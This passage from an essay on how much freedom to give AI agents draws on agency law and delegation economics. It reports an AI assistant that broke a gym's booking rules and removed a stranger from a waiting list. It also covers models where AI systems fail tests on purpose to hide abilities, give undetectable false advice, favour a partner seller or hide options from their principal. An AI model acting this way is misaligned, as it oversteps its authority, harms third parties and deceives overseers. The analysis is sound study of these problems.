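In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported a case that tests these ideas. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, a man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to get him a place in a morning class at his gym. The assistant booked him in for months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that when Andrew later asked the assistant to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list.

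The advance bookings are the simpler part. Andrew had asked for a place in a class, and a reasonable assistant would assume that a gym member wants to follow the gym's booking rules unless he indicates otherwise. Breaking the limit on advance bookings was neither necessary nor incidental to his request, even if it was effective.

The waiting list is more difficult because Andrew could move up only if somebody ahead of him left or dropped back, so a test based on necessity alone might seem to permit the removal. But people normally move up a list because someone withdraws or the gym makes an exception, and Andrew could reasonably have meant "ask the gym". If neither was possible, the assistant had no authorised way to do what he wanted and should have told him so.

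Even an explicit order from Andrew to remove the stranger would have shown only what Andrew wanted. The stranger's place wasn't his to take away, so he couldn't authorise anyone else to take it. Similarly, the manager can give up her own protections, but she can't waive the supplier's limit on glove purchases.

Axios concludes that an AI trained to pursue a goal doesn't automatically acquire human judgement about acceptable means. That is true, but the assistant probably had the relevant information. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described in 2018 was rewarded for moving boxes and had no concept of a vase. Today's language models have learned from vast amounts of text, including text about queues. If Andrew had asked his assistant whether it is acceptable to remove a stranger from a waiting list, it would very likely have said no. Riedl and Desai also note that alignment training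 makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. The assistant may have known the norm but not applied it while pursuing the booking. If so, teaching it more about norms wouldn't help much.

Riedl and Desai expected other companies' systems to catch many such mistakes, because an agent acting on a vague instruction would have to go through a series of websites, each of which would probably check the user's identity and ability to pay. But the gym's system allowed the removal. These checks are better at stopping a purchase the user can't afford than at protecting someone outside the transaction.

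### Can a test for people apply to software?

One objection is that AI systems aren't agents in the legal sense. As Kolt notes, the American Law Institute's text requires an agent to be an individual, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. A person also has to agree to become an agent. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs.

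Much of the test still applies despite this objection, because it concerns what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. We can ask that about Andrew's assistant without deciding whether it has beliefs. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that courts can use objective standards of this kind to impose liability for what AI agents do.

The pressures that keep human agents within their authority are harder to replace. Employers can offer a human agent a bonus, but a bonus has no effect on an AI system unless somebody designs the system to seek money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that designing it that way would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong problem, because human agents tend to lack motivation while AI agents often lack competence. Andrew's assistant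 doesn't fit either description well, since it pursued his goal relentlessly and was, if anything, too good at it.

Monitoring has limits too. An AI agent may act too quickly for a person to follow, and people often delegate tasks whose results they can't easily judge. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but Kolt warns that they may have the same weaknesses. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, someone still has to act on it.

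A user also can't assume that an AI agent is loyal. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never find out about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Kolt accepts that there is only limited evidence of AI agents pursuing interests of their own, but the companies that build them certainly have interests. A user can't rely on an agent's loyalty to fill the gaps in an instruction if the agent puts someone else's interests first.

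A principal can dismiss a human agent who exceeds their authority, a court can order the agent to pay damages, and the agent's reputation may suffer. Kolt doubts that such sanctions would deter an AI agent, since by default it doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. If the gym banned Andrew, he would have good reason to supervise his assistant more closely, but unless somebody changed the assistant, it might well do the same thing at his next gym.

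## How much freedom should a principal give for a single decision?

Agency law determines what an agent may infer when a principal leaves something unsaid. The principal can avoid some of the resulting disputes by setting limits when she gives the instruction, but then she has to decide how tight to make them. Most economists who study this choice build on the same model. Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977, according to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023).

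In Holmström's model, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't and wants a slightly different result. The principal can't pay it for choosing well. All she can do is fix beforehand the options it may choose from, which economists call the *delegation set*. A larger set lets the agent make more use of what it knows, but also gives it more room to follow its own preferences. (The model covers one decision. Budgets that link many decisions, which the economist Alexander Frankel has studied, are a separate tool.)

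### Choosing the size of an order

Suppose the clinic will need between 0 and 100 boxes of gloves next month, and every amount in that range is equally likely. The agent knows the amount, but the manager doesn't. Let $t$ be the amount the clinic needs and $a$ the amount the agent orders, both as fractions of 100 boxes. The manager's loss is $(a-t)^2$, so it is four times as large when the order is off by 20 boxes as when it is off by 10.

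The agent aims at $t+b$, where $b$ is the agent's *bias*. The manager knows $b$. The agent might want the extra boxes because nurses complain to it when gloves run out, while nobody complains about a full cupboard.

If the manager doesn't delegate, her best order is 50 boxes, and her average loss is 1/12. If she lets the agent order freely, it always orders $b$ too much and she loses $b^2$. She can also set a ceiling and let the agent order anything up to it.

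With a bias of 10 boxes, the best ceiling is 90. When the clinic needs 80 boxes or fewer, the agent orders 10 too many. When the clinic needs more than 80, the agent wants more than 90 but can order only 90. That is five too many if the clinic needs 85, and five too few if it needs 95.

To find the best ceiling $c$ for any bias, notice that it changes the order only when the clinic needs more than $c-b$. Those needs average $(1+c-b)/2$. If the manager knew only that the need was in that range, she would order the average, so the best ceiling is the one that equals it:

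$$c = \frac{1+c-b}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad c = 1-b$$

Her average loss is then

$$b^2(1-2b) + \int_{1-2b}^{1}(1-b-t)^2\,dt \;=\; b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$$

The first term on the left covers the months when the agent stays under the ceiling, and the integral covers the months when it hits the ceiling. The formula holds for biases up to 1/2. At a bias of 1/2, the ceiling is 50 boxes and the agent always orders exactly 50, so the manager might as well place the order herself.

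| What the manager does | Loss if the bias is 10 boxes | Loss if the bias is 30 boxes | Loss if the bias is 50 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 50 boxes herself | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Lets the agent order freely | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Sets the best ceiling | 0.0087 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

If left free, an agent with a bias of 30 boxes does worse than a manager who knows nothing about next month. But with a ceiling of 70 boxes, it does much better than she would. If she considered only leaving the agent free or doing the job herself, she would take the job back and lose about 50% more than she had to. With a bias of 10 boxes, delegating without a ceiling already gives almost all of the benefit.

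### Forbidding the middle

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best delegation set for a much wider class of preferences. They found that an unbroken range of options is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise the principal may do better by forbidding some options in the middle, for example when the agent reacts too little to circumstances.

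Suppose the agent dislikes unusual orders. It wants 60 boxes when the clinic needs 100, and 40 when the clinic needs none, so it moves only a fifth as far from 50 as it should. If the manager lets it order freely, she loses about 0.053 on average. If she allows only orders of 25 or 75 boxes, it picks 75 whenever the clinic needs more than 50. Although the agent has far fewer options, its choices now reflect more of what it knows, and her average loss falls to about 0.021.

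Judges also restrict juries' choices. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe jurors who think the defendant may have committed murder but definitely didn't commit manslaughter. They may be tempted to compromise by convicting the defendant of manslaughter, so the judge tells them they can't.

### Do closer interests justify more freedom?

In the order-size model, the manager does better with a less biased agent and gives it more freedom, because the ceiling $1-b$ rises as the bias $b$ falls. Anesi and Seidmann call the preference for less biased agents the Ally Principle. The principle is a sensible starting point, but it depends on details of the model, as does the link between shared interests and freedom.

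One such detail is the assumption that the clinic could need any number of boxes. Suppose instead that it needs either 40 or 80, with equal chances, and that the agent has a bias of 10. The manager can allow exactly two orders, 40 and 80. When the clinic needs 40, the agent would like 50, but 40 is closer to that than 80 is, so it orders correctly. The same two options work for any bias up to 20 boxes, so the manager has no reason to prefer a less biased agent within that range or to give it more freedom. If the bias rises to 25, her best response is to move both options up, to 45 and 85. The agent still has two options, though one is now larger than the clinic ever needs. Anesi and Seidmann show that this pattern holds generally when there are finitely many possible needs: a small increase in bias typically shifts the options without removing any.

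The example also assumes that the agent already knows what the clinic needs. If it has to count the stock and ask around first, it may not bother. Ball and Gao show that, for a range of effort levels, the manager would rather have a slightly biased agent than an unbiased one. An unbiased agent that hasn't checked would guess 50 boxes. The manager could discourage guessing by forbidding orders between 40 and 60, but an agent that still hadn't checked would then have to order 10 boxes more or fewer than she would want. An agent with a bias of 10 would guess 60. If she forbids orders between 50 and 70, an agent that hasn't checked must choose between 50 and 70, which it dislikes equally. If it then picks the one she prefers, it orders 50, the same as she would have. She therefore loses less by discouraging guessing when the agent is slightly biased, though she still loses something in months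 when the right order falls inside the forbidden range.

Greater expertise doesn't always help the manager either. With the original range of needs and an expert agent whose bias is 20 boxes, she loses about 0.029 under the best ceiling. She can do better with an amateur who has the same bias but can tell only whether the clinic needs more or less than 50 boxes. She allows orders of 25 or 75. When the need is low, the amateur expects it to be about 25 and would like to order 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75. It therefore picks the order she wants, and her loss is only about 0.021. The expert, given the same two options, would order 75 whenever the clinic needed more than 30. Anesi and Seidmann found that for every intermediate level of bias, some amateur serves the principal better than the expert does.

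### When the manager doesn't know the bias

The manager may have only a rough idea of how biased her agent is, particularly if it is a new piece of software. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the order-size model to AI agents whose preferences are uncertain. If $\bar b$ is the average bias she expects and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, the best ceiling is

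$$c = 1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}$$

as long as no possible bias is larger than the ceiling. A manager who knows that the bias is 20 boxes should set a ceiling of 80. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the ceiling falls to about 78, and if it is equally likely to be 0 or 40, to about 72. Uncertainty justifies less freedom even when the expected bias stays the same, because large biases cost her disproportionately more than small ones.

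The principal can't solve this by asking the agent how biased it is and setting the limit accordingly. She would set a lower ceiling for a more biased agent, so a more biased agent would claim to be less biased than it is. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under the same condition, no menu of limits does better than one ceiling for everyone. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar conclusion for principals who mind large errors much more than small ones.

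The manager may also not know how often each need arises, perhaps because the clinic has just opened. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that she judges a rule by its worst result across all possible needs. Any fixed rule that lets the agent use what it knows exposes her to the agent's full bias at some level of need, so a tighter ceiling doesn't improve the worst case. She should allow any order up to 100 boxes if the bias is at most 50, and otherwise fix every order at 50 boxes.

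She can do better by choosing the limits at random. With a bias of 50 boxes, the worst-case loss under the best fixed rule is 0.25. Suppose that with probability 1/3 she orders 25 boxes, and otherwise lets the agent order anything from 50 to 100. Her average loss is then at most about 0.19, because the two arrangements do badly at different levels of need. The best random rule always allows one modest default order, always forbids the orders just above it, and sometimes allows a range of larger ones. He and colleagues show that the same rule is best when she knows only the largest bias the agent could have.

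Principals commonly set a fixed default and require a stronger case for exceeding it, whereas few managers would set purchasing limits by lottery. In an example from He and colleagues, a dean lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher one only for an exceptional candidate.

### Beliefs, values and reach

In most of these examples, the agent knows the facts and the only worry is what it wants, but real agents can also be wrong about the facts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assesses an agent by how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

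One of their examples shows how accuracy and values trade off. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, and he can first look in a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If Bob shared her values, his choices would be worth about 2.33 to her. But whenever he opens the box, he receives either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal chances, and he acts on his own payoff. This lowers the value to her to about 1.92. His extra information adds 0.33 for Alice and his different values subtract 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his values were slightly closer to hers, or his information slightly better, she should delegate.

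### Delegating everything or one kind of problem

A principal might want an agent that she could trust with any decision at all. Suppose first that the two share the same values, so only beliefs matter. The principal *totally trusts* the agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity $X$ to be at least $t$, she also expects $X$ to be at least $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\ge t$$

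Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's. Dorst and others (2021) proved that the principal would be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent in this sense. Herrmann and colleagues build on that proof.

Their simplest example has two possible states, say a busy month and a quiet month at the clinic, which the manager thinks are equally likely. The agent is 80% confident that the month will be busy when it will be, and 90% confident that it will be quiet when it will be. The manager can decide whether to stock up or leave the decision to the agent. She gains 1 if the decision suits the month and loses 1 if it doesn't. If she decides herself, she can only guess, so she expects 0. If she delegates, she gets 1, because the agent, though never certain, always thinks the true state is more likely.

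When values may differ too, the condition becomes much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. She is then willing to delegate every problem only if, whenever she prefers one act to another, the agent does too. They assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. The condition is this strict because "every problem" includes choices between just two acts. If she prefers one of them and the agent does not, she would rather choose for herself.

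The purchasing agent with a bias of 10 boxes fails this test, because when the clinic needs 50 boxes, the manager prefers ordering 50 to ordering 60, and the agent prefers 60. Yet the same agent made no mistakes when the clinic needed either 40 or 80 boxes and the manager allowed only those two orders, so an agent who is unfit to handle the full range of problems can still be ideal for one kind.

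Herrmann and colleagues use bets on rain to make the same point about beliefs. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent's forecast is either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is badly underconfident, with rain certain when the forecast is 60% and impossible when it is 40%. The table shows her expected gain at three possible prices.

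| Price of the ticket | She decides without the forecast | The agent decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At 0.90 the agent refuses the ticket even when rain is certain, because it thinks rain is only 60% likely. If the principal knew the forecast, she would overrule the agent. But without the forecast she would refuse the ticket too, so she loses nothing by delegating. For this kind of bet, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at every price, even though she and the agent would often disagree. She would do better still by getting the forecast and deciding for herself, if she had the time (last column).

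### An agent that meets new problems

An agent with more reach than the principal also faces decisions that she would never face herself. To decide whether to delegate, she therefore has to compare how well the agent would handle the decisions it would face with how well she would handle her own.

In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. Alice's boxes have expected values of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut and averages about 0.67 per box across all three. Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9 per box across his five. Alice would still gain by delegating to him if he kept up to about 1.2 per box for himself. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to harm her could be worth using, if its worst options were better for her than her own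 best ones.

More reach is less clearly good outside the example, because real problems don't always let an agent avoid a bad option without harm, as Bob can by leaving a bad box shut. A clinic manager with an hour a week might compare three suppliers, while a software agent might open talks with 300 in one night. The agent could find a much better price, but it could also leave the clinic choosing between a bad contract and several angry suppliers. The manager might never have tried to buy enough gloves to hit a supplier's limit, so she would never have had to think about opening a second account. Even an agent whose judgement she fully trusts may be a poor choice if it would meet much worse problems than she would.

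This gives the manager a reason to limit where the agent looks as well as what it may choose. With a list of approved suppliers, she would miss some bargains, but the agent would mostly face the kinds of problem she had in mind when she gave the instruction.

### Do these models suit AI?

Economists and AI researchers have disagreed about how much we can learn about AI from principal-agent models. The economist Robin Hanson argued that an AI catastrophe caused by a failure of delegation would require a far larger failure than those economists have studied, and he took this as evidence against such a catastrophe. He was criticising a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied that the scenario doesn't depend on unusually large failures of delegation. Its worst losses come later, when AI systems use what they have gained to acquire influence.

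A more basic problem is that most of the models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. The manager in the order-size model knows that the agent will order some number of boxes, so a second account can't surprise her. But many people who worry about AI accidents are worried about actions that nobody thought of. Hanson answers that ordinary principals are often unaware of things too, and that economists could model this. They could, but a model in which the manager overlooks a harmful option will mostly show that the option harms her, and a real manager can't use it to find out whether she has overlooked one.

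Economists have made more progress with unknown bias. Classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI, but several recent models drop this assumption. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the AI's abilities are unknown. In their model, an AI system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. The developer sets a ceiling for the system, such as a limit on spending or tool use, based on its test score.

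If more capable systems are less biased, testing lets the developer do as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias, because only the capable systems can earn the higher ceiling. If more capable systems are more biased, she would like to give some high scorers a lower ceiling, but then they would score badly on purpose. Testing then gains her nothing, and she should set one ceiling for all systems. The value of a test therefore depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased, which the model takes as given.

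*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that may be either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. The AI advises on which patients to treat, and the designer limits the information it receives instead of its actions. Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and gains 1 for each correct treatment and loses 1 for each wrong one. An attribute splits the patients into a 40% group, who all need treatment, and a 60% group, who don't. A helpful AI reports this, and the designer gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This also adds up to 40% of all patients, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the larger group, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

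The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI information that separates only a small group from everyone else. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can distinguish only 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. But then a helpful AI can do little good. The order-size model has the same trade-off, but here the designer doesn't need to know the size of the bias.

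These newer models still assume that the agent consistently pursues stable preferences. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not do so. They think their strict conditions for delegating everything are still informative, because delegation should be even harder with an inconsistent, opaque agent.

Nearly all the models also assume that the agent cannot choose a forbidden option. If the manager forbids orders above 90 boxes, the agent in the model orders 90. But Andrew's assistant made gym bookings months ahead even though the gym didn't allow them. A limit stated only in the manager's message works only if the agent obeys it, so a hard limit on the clinic's payment card matches the models' assumption better.

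Finally, the principal has to keep to the limits she set. If an agent with a bias of 10 boxes orders 60, the manager can work out that the clinic needs 50 and will be tempted to cut the order. If she does this regularly, an agent that notices will start asking for 70, and she will learn less from its orders. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. Here, the manager benefits from the agent's knowledge only if she gives up some effective control. That may be harder with software than with an employee, because she can change the software's limits whenever she likes.

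## How does the best amount of freedom change when the agent decides repeatedly?

If the clinic manager considers one order at a time, a ceiling is her best tool, but the agent still orders too much whenever it stays below the ceiling. Over many orders, she can also limit the orders as a group and leave each one to the agent. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) worked out when group limits are best for a principal who doesn't know her agent's preferences and wants to do as well as possible if those preferences are the worst they could be.

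### Grading on a curve

In a draft of that article, Frankel (2011) gives the example of a school that relies on a teacher to grade a class. The school and the teacher both want better students to get higher grades, but the teacher may be too generous or too harsh, or may give too many A's and too many fails. The school hasn't read the students' work, so it can't correct the grades one by one.

A school can impose a strict curve, under which the top 10% of students get an A, the next 15% get an A−, and so on. The teacher then decides only how the students rank. A generous teacher can't create extra A's, and can give one to a weaker student only by taking it from a stronger one. As long as a teacher wants better students to get higher grades, they will rank the class honestly, whatever their other preferences. Frankel calls an arrangement *aligned delegation* if it leads every possible agent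 to act as though the agent shared the principal's preferences.

The school could instead let the teacher give any grades that average 3.0. This works well if the teacher is equally generous or harsh with everyone, and it lets the grades show that two students are far ahead of the rest. But a teacher who likes to give every student a B can still do so, because a class of B's averages 3.0, while the strict curve would prevent this. The school should use the average if it suspects only uniform generosity or harshness, and the curve if the teacher's bias might take any form. If it suspects that the teacher exaggerates or flattens the differences between students, Frankel's solution is to fix the spread of the grades as well as their average.

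A curve requires the teacher to see all the work before grading any of it. When decisions arrive one at a time, Frankel replaces the curve with a *quota*, a list of actions that the agent must use once each. For example, a supervisor might have a fixed list of bonuses and cross each one off after awarding it. Quotas require more agreement between principal and agent than curves do. Two people can agree on which employees are better and still disagree about whether to give the top bonus to a middling employee now or save it for a later employee they haven't yet evaluated.

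### One total for many orders

The order-size model shows how much a principal can gain from a fixed average. Suppose the clinic belongs to a chain with $n$ branches. Each branch independently needs between 0 and 100 boxes, with every amount equally likely. The agent learns all the needs and then orders for every branch on the same day. The manager requires the orders to average 50 boxes, or 1/2 in the model's units, and lets the agent divide the total among the branches as it likes.

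Let $t_i$ be what branch $i$ needs and $a_i$ what the agent orders for it. With a bias of $b$, the agent wants to minimise

$$\sum_i (a_i-t_i-b)^2=\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2-2b\sum_i (a_i-t_i)+nb^2$$

The orders must add up to $n/2$ and the agent can't change the needs, so nothing it does affects the last two terms. The bias therefore cancels, and the agent can only minimise the first term, which is the manager's own loss.

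Because losses are squared, the agent does best to spread any gap between the total need and the total order evenly. If three branches need 20, 60 and 100 boxes, they need 60 on average, so it orders 10 too few for each: 10, 50 and 90. Each order is therefore off by the difference between the average need $\bar t$ and 1/2. A single need has a variance of 1/12, and the average of $n$ independent needs has a variance $n$ times smaller, so the manager's expected loss per order is

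$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\bar t-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]=\frac{1}{12n}$$

With 100 branches, this is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0087 for the best ceiling on each order when the bias is 10 boxes. The typical error falls from about nine boxes to about three. The formula allows an occasional order slightly below zero, which would mean sending boxes back. With one branch, a fixed total is the same as the manager ordering 50 boxes herself, but it does better than the ceiling once there are ten branches.

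So a principal can gain by limiting the series of decisions as a whole rather than each decision separately. Under a fixed total, the agent has less freedom over the total but more over each order. It can order 100 boxes for a branch that needs them, which a ceiling of 90 would prevent. The manager also no longer has to know how biased the agent is. The case for a fixed total is stronger when the agent is more biased, because the ceiling then works less well. With a bias of 30 boxes, two branches are enough to make the fixed total better.

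Under a fixed total, the agent must order all 5,000 boxes even when the branches need fewer. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, considers caps instead. When the agent has a constant bias, the cap is a ceiling on the weighted average of its actions, and it may be exactly the best rule. More generally, caps bring the principal close to her ideal result when there are many independent decisions. With 100 branches and a bias of 10 boxes, a cap averaging 50 boxes per branch would work almost exactly like a fixed total, because the agent would want to order less only if the average need fell below 40 boxes, a chance of about 3 in 10,000. A cap is more useful when the bias is very small, since the agent will then often order less when the branches need less.

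*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) also gives conditions under which linking all decisions through one budget is optimal. Adding limits on particular categories sometimes helps, though. In Galperti (2015), *Delegating Resource Allocation*, a government wants more public spending than society does, but both would divide any given amount among the public services in the same way. If the government's bias is weak, society should set a fairly high cap on total spending. The government reaches that cap when every service needs a lot of money. When only one does, such as national security during a threat, the government can overspend on that service and stay under the cap. A separate cap on each service prevents this.

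If the bias is strong, the government always spends up to the cap on total spending, so limits on particular services would only distort how it divides the money. A principal who sets many detailed limits may therefore have a less biased agent than one who sets a single limit.

### Orders that arrive one at a time

The clinic's purchasing agent places 100 orders over a year, rather than ordering for 100 branches on the same day, and each time it has to guess what the clinic will need later. Suppose the manager fixes the total for two orders at 100 boxes. The clinic needs 80 now, and the agent expects it to need 50 next time, which would leave it 30 short overall. The agent splits the shortage equally, so it orders 65 boxes now and leaves 35 for the second order.

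Frankel gives the manager's loss in this case as 1/16 per order, or 0.0625, and about 0.051 when there are three orders. The general formula follows from how the agent spreads each surprise. If an unusual need arises when $k$ orders remain, including the current one, the agent spreads the difference over all $k$. This adds $1/(12k^2)$ to the expected loss on each of them, or $1/(12k)$ altogether. Adding up the surprises and dividing by the number of orders gives

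$$\frac{1}{12n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

For 100 orders the loss is about 0.0043, five times the loss when the agent knows all the needs beforehand but half the loss under the ceiling. It now takes 42 orders, rather than ten, for the fixed total to do better than the ceiling.

| Rule for 100 orders | Loss per order if the bias is 10 boxes | Loss per order if the bias is 30 boxes |
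|---|---|---|
| Best ceiling on each order | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Fixed total, needs arrive one at a time | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Fixed list of order sizes, all needs known first | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Fixed total, all needs known first | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The fixed list in the table works like the strict grading curve. The manager specifies 100 order sizes, spaced evenly from about 1 box to about 99, and the agent matches them to the branches. She loses about twice as much this way as she would by fixing the total, but she is protected against more kinds of bias.

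When needs arrive one at a time, most of the loss comes at the end. The last order has to be whatever remains of the total, and its expected loss is about 0.14, higher than the 0.083 the manager would expect to lose by ordering 50 boxes with no information. Each of the last nine orders has a higher expected loss than it would under the ceiling. Siemroth, an economist at the University of Essex, points to evidence of a related problem in real organisations: when budgets expire at the end of the year, agents spend sizable parts of them on unneeded or low-priority items. The manager could reduce the problem by letting the agent carry some of the balance into the next year.

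The agent also has to plan across the whole series of orders. A program that treats each order as a separate task, with a bias of 10 boxes, would order about 60 boxes each time. It would use up the year's 5,000 boxes after about 83 orders, leaving none for the other 17. A fixed total limits how much such a program can buy but doesn't cancel the program's bias.

### When a limit on the total fails

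Fixing the total cancels the bias because the bias is the same for every order. If the agent instead wants 20 extra boxes for half the branches, where the nurses complain loudly, and none for the others, fixing the total removes only the average bias of 10 boxes. The favoured branches then get about 10 too many and the others about 10 too few. With 100 branches, the manager loses about 0.011 per order. A strict grading curve has the same weakness, because a teacher can still rank favoured students higher.

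The agent might also react too little to circumstances, like the one in the single-order model whose orders moved only a fifth as far from 50 boxes as they should. Its orders already average about 50, so requiring a fixed total changes almost nothing, and the manager still loses about 0.053. A list of order sizes would force it to place some very large and very small orders, and it would place the larger ones where the need is greater because it still wants to order more there.

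For a budget to work well, the manager must also know the normal average. If the branches really need 60 boxes on average and she fixes the average order at 50, every order is about 10 boxes too small, however many orders the agent places. Her mistake adds 0.01 to the loss per order, the same amount she would lose by letting an agent with a bias of 10 boxes order freely.

Even if she has the long-run average right, the branches' needs may rise and fall together, as in a bad flu season. If the correlation between any two branches' needs is 0.2, the loss per order with 100 branches is about 0.017, twice the loss under the ceiling. She would do better to let the total depend on something she can observe herself, such as the number of patients.

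A total doesn't protect against harms that can't offset one another. The agent can make up for ordering ten boxes too many in March by ordering ten fewer in April, but it can't make up for losing the clinic's licence. It could also open the second account and stay within its total. Frankel shows that the principal's loss per decision approaches zero as the series gets longer, if no single decision remains important compared with all the others together. The two-year contract fails this condition because it would settle about 200 orders at once. The manager still needs separate rules for acts like these, however well she sets the budget.

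Finally, the options may change. A list of order sizes that the manager writes in January won't include the bulk offer that a distributor makes in June. She could try to learn from experience which options are available and adjust the rules as she goes, but the agent may have a reason to hide some of them. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023) studies a principal who repeatedly announces which proposals she will accept. The agent then submits one, and only the agent can see the value of every option. An agent that cares as much about the future as the present may hide an option that is good for the principal but less good for itself. For example, a purchasing agent might never mention a cheap supplier it dislikes, because the manager would insist on using that supplier from then on. With an agent this patient, no rule can guarantee that the principal's average shortfall will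 disappear, however long she learns.

### Freedom that an agent earns and loses

In Frankel's models, the principal sets the limits at the start and doesn't change them in response to the agent's behaviour. But many principals give an agent more freedom after good conduct and less after bad. Economists have also studied principals who use future freedom as a reward because they can't, or don't want to, pay for good decisions.

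In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) analyse a principal who faces a long series of projects. In each period, she either freezes projects or lets the agent decide whether to start one, according to a review of the published version, *Repeated delegation* (2020). She wants to adopt good projects and skip bad ones, but only the agent can tell them apart, and it wants to adopt them all. The clinic would have this problem if its agent liked every bulk discount, including those on gloves that would expire before anyone used them.

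The agent has no immediate reason to turn down a bad project, but does so because the principal will let it adopt some bad ones later in return. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best arrangements are a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes. The principal can't commit to rewarding the agent for ever, which limits what she can promise. In similar models where the principal can commit more firmly, the agent's rewards often come late in the relationship. In this model, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. The organisation becomes more conservative and earns less revenue in total, but gets a better return on the projects it adopts.

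Martellini and Menzio (2023) found in *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination* that the agent can lose its freedom even if the principal can commit herself. In their model, a firm is biased against applicants from one group, and a labour market authority wants to limit the effect of this bias but cannot judge the applicants. On a scale where the average applicant scores zero, the authority wants the firm to hire anyone above zero, while the firm would hire only people above some higher score.

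The best regulation begins by leaving the decisions to the firm but attaches consequences to them. If the firm hires an applicant from the group, it can expect to keep control for longer and faces less pressure to hire next time, so it can be a little choosier. Rejecting the applicant shortens the time it can expect to keep control and increases the pressure. After enough rejections, a lottery decides whether the firm gets another chance or the authority takes over for good. Once in charge, the authority hires every applicant from the group regardless of quality. It gains nothing from this on average, because the average applicant scores zero, but the prospect of a takeover is useful because the firm wants to avoid it.

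The authority eventually takes over with probability 1, even though the firm always has some chance of hiring the next applicant. This happens because the authority can't tell a biased firm from an unlucky one. Any firm that keeps hiring will sooner or later meet a long run of weak applicants, and rejecting them will look like discrimination. A purchasing agent could lose its freedom in the same way if its manager punished it for every failed delivery without knowing which ones it could have prevented.

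Bird and Frug (2016), in *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, reach the opposite end point. Suppose the manager wants the agent to take on tedious jobs, such as correcting old invoices, and can reward it only by letting it buy from its favourite supplier when that supplier has an offer. Only the agent notices when a job or an offer comes up. The manager could promise it three of these purchases or let it make as many as come up in the next three months. Bird and Frug show that a time allowance starting immediately is the best reward. It rewards the agent as quickly as the offers arrive, which leaves the manager more room to reward the next job. The reward still to come also depends only on the time left, not on how many offers have come up. But each new job extends the allowance until it becomes permanent, and the manager then has nothing left to offer for more work.

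In all three models, the principal eventually can't use freedom to motivate the agent, because she has either withdrawn it or granted all of it. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, likewise found that a firm moves from flexibility to rigidity and its profits decline as it keeps its earlier promises. A purchasing agent with little freedom after ten years therefore hasn't necessarily behaved badly. Rewarding good conduct with freedom can still be worthwhile, since the principal benefits while the arrangement lasts.

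### Reviewing the agent halfway through

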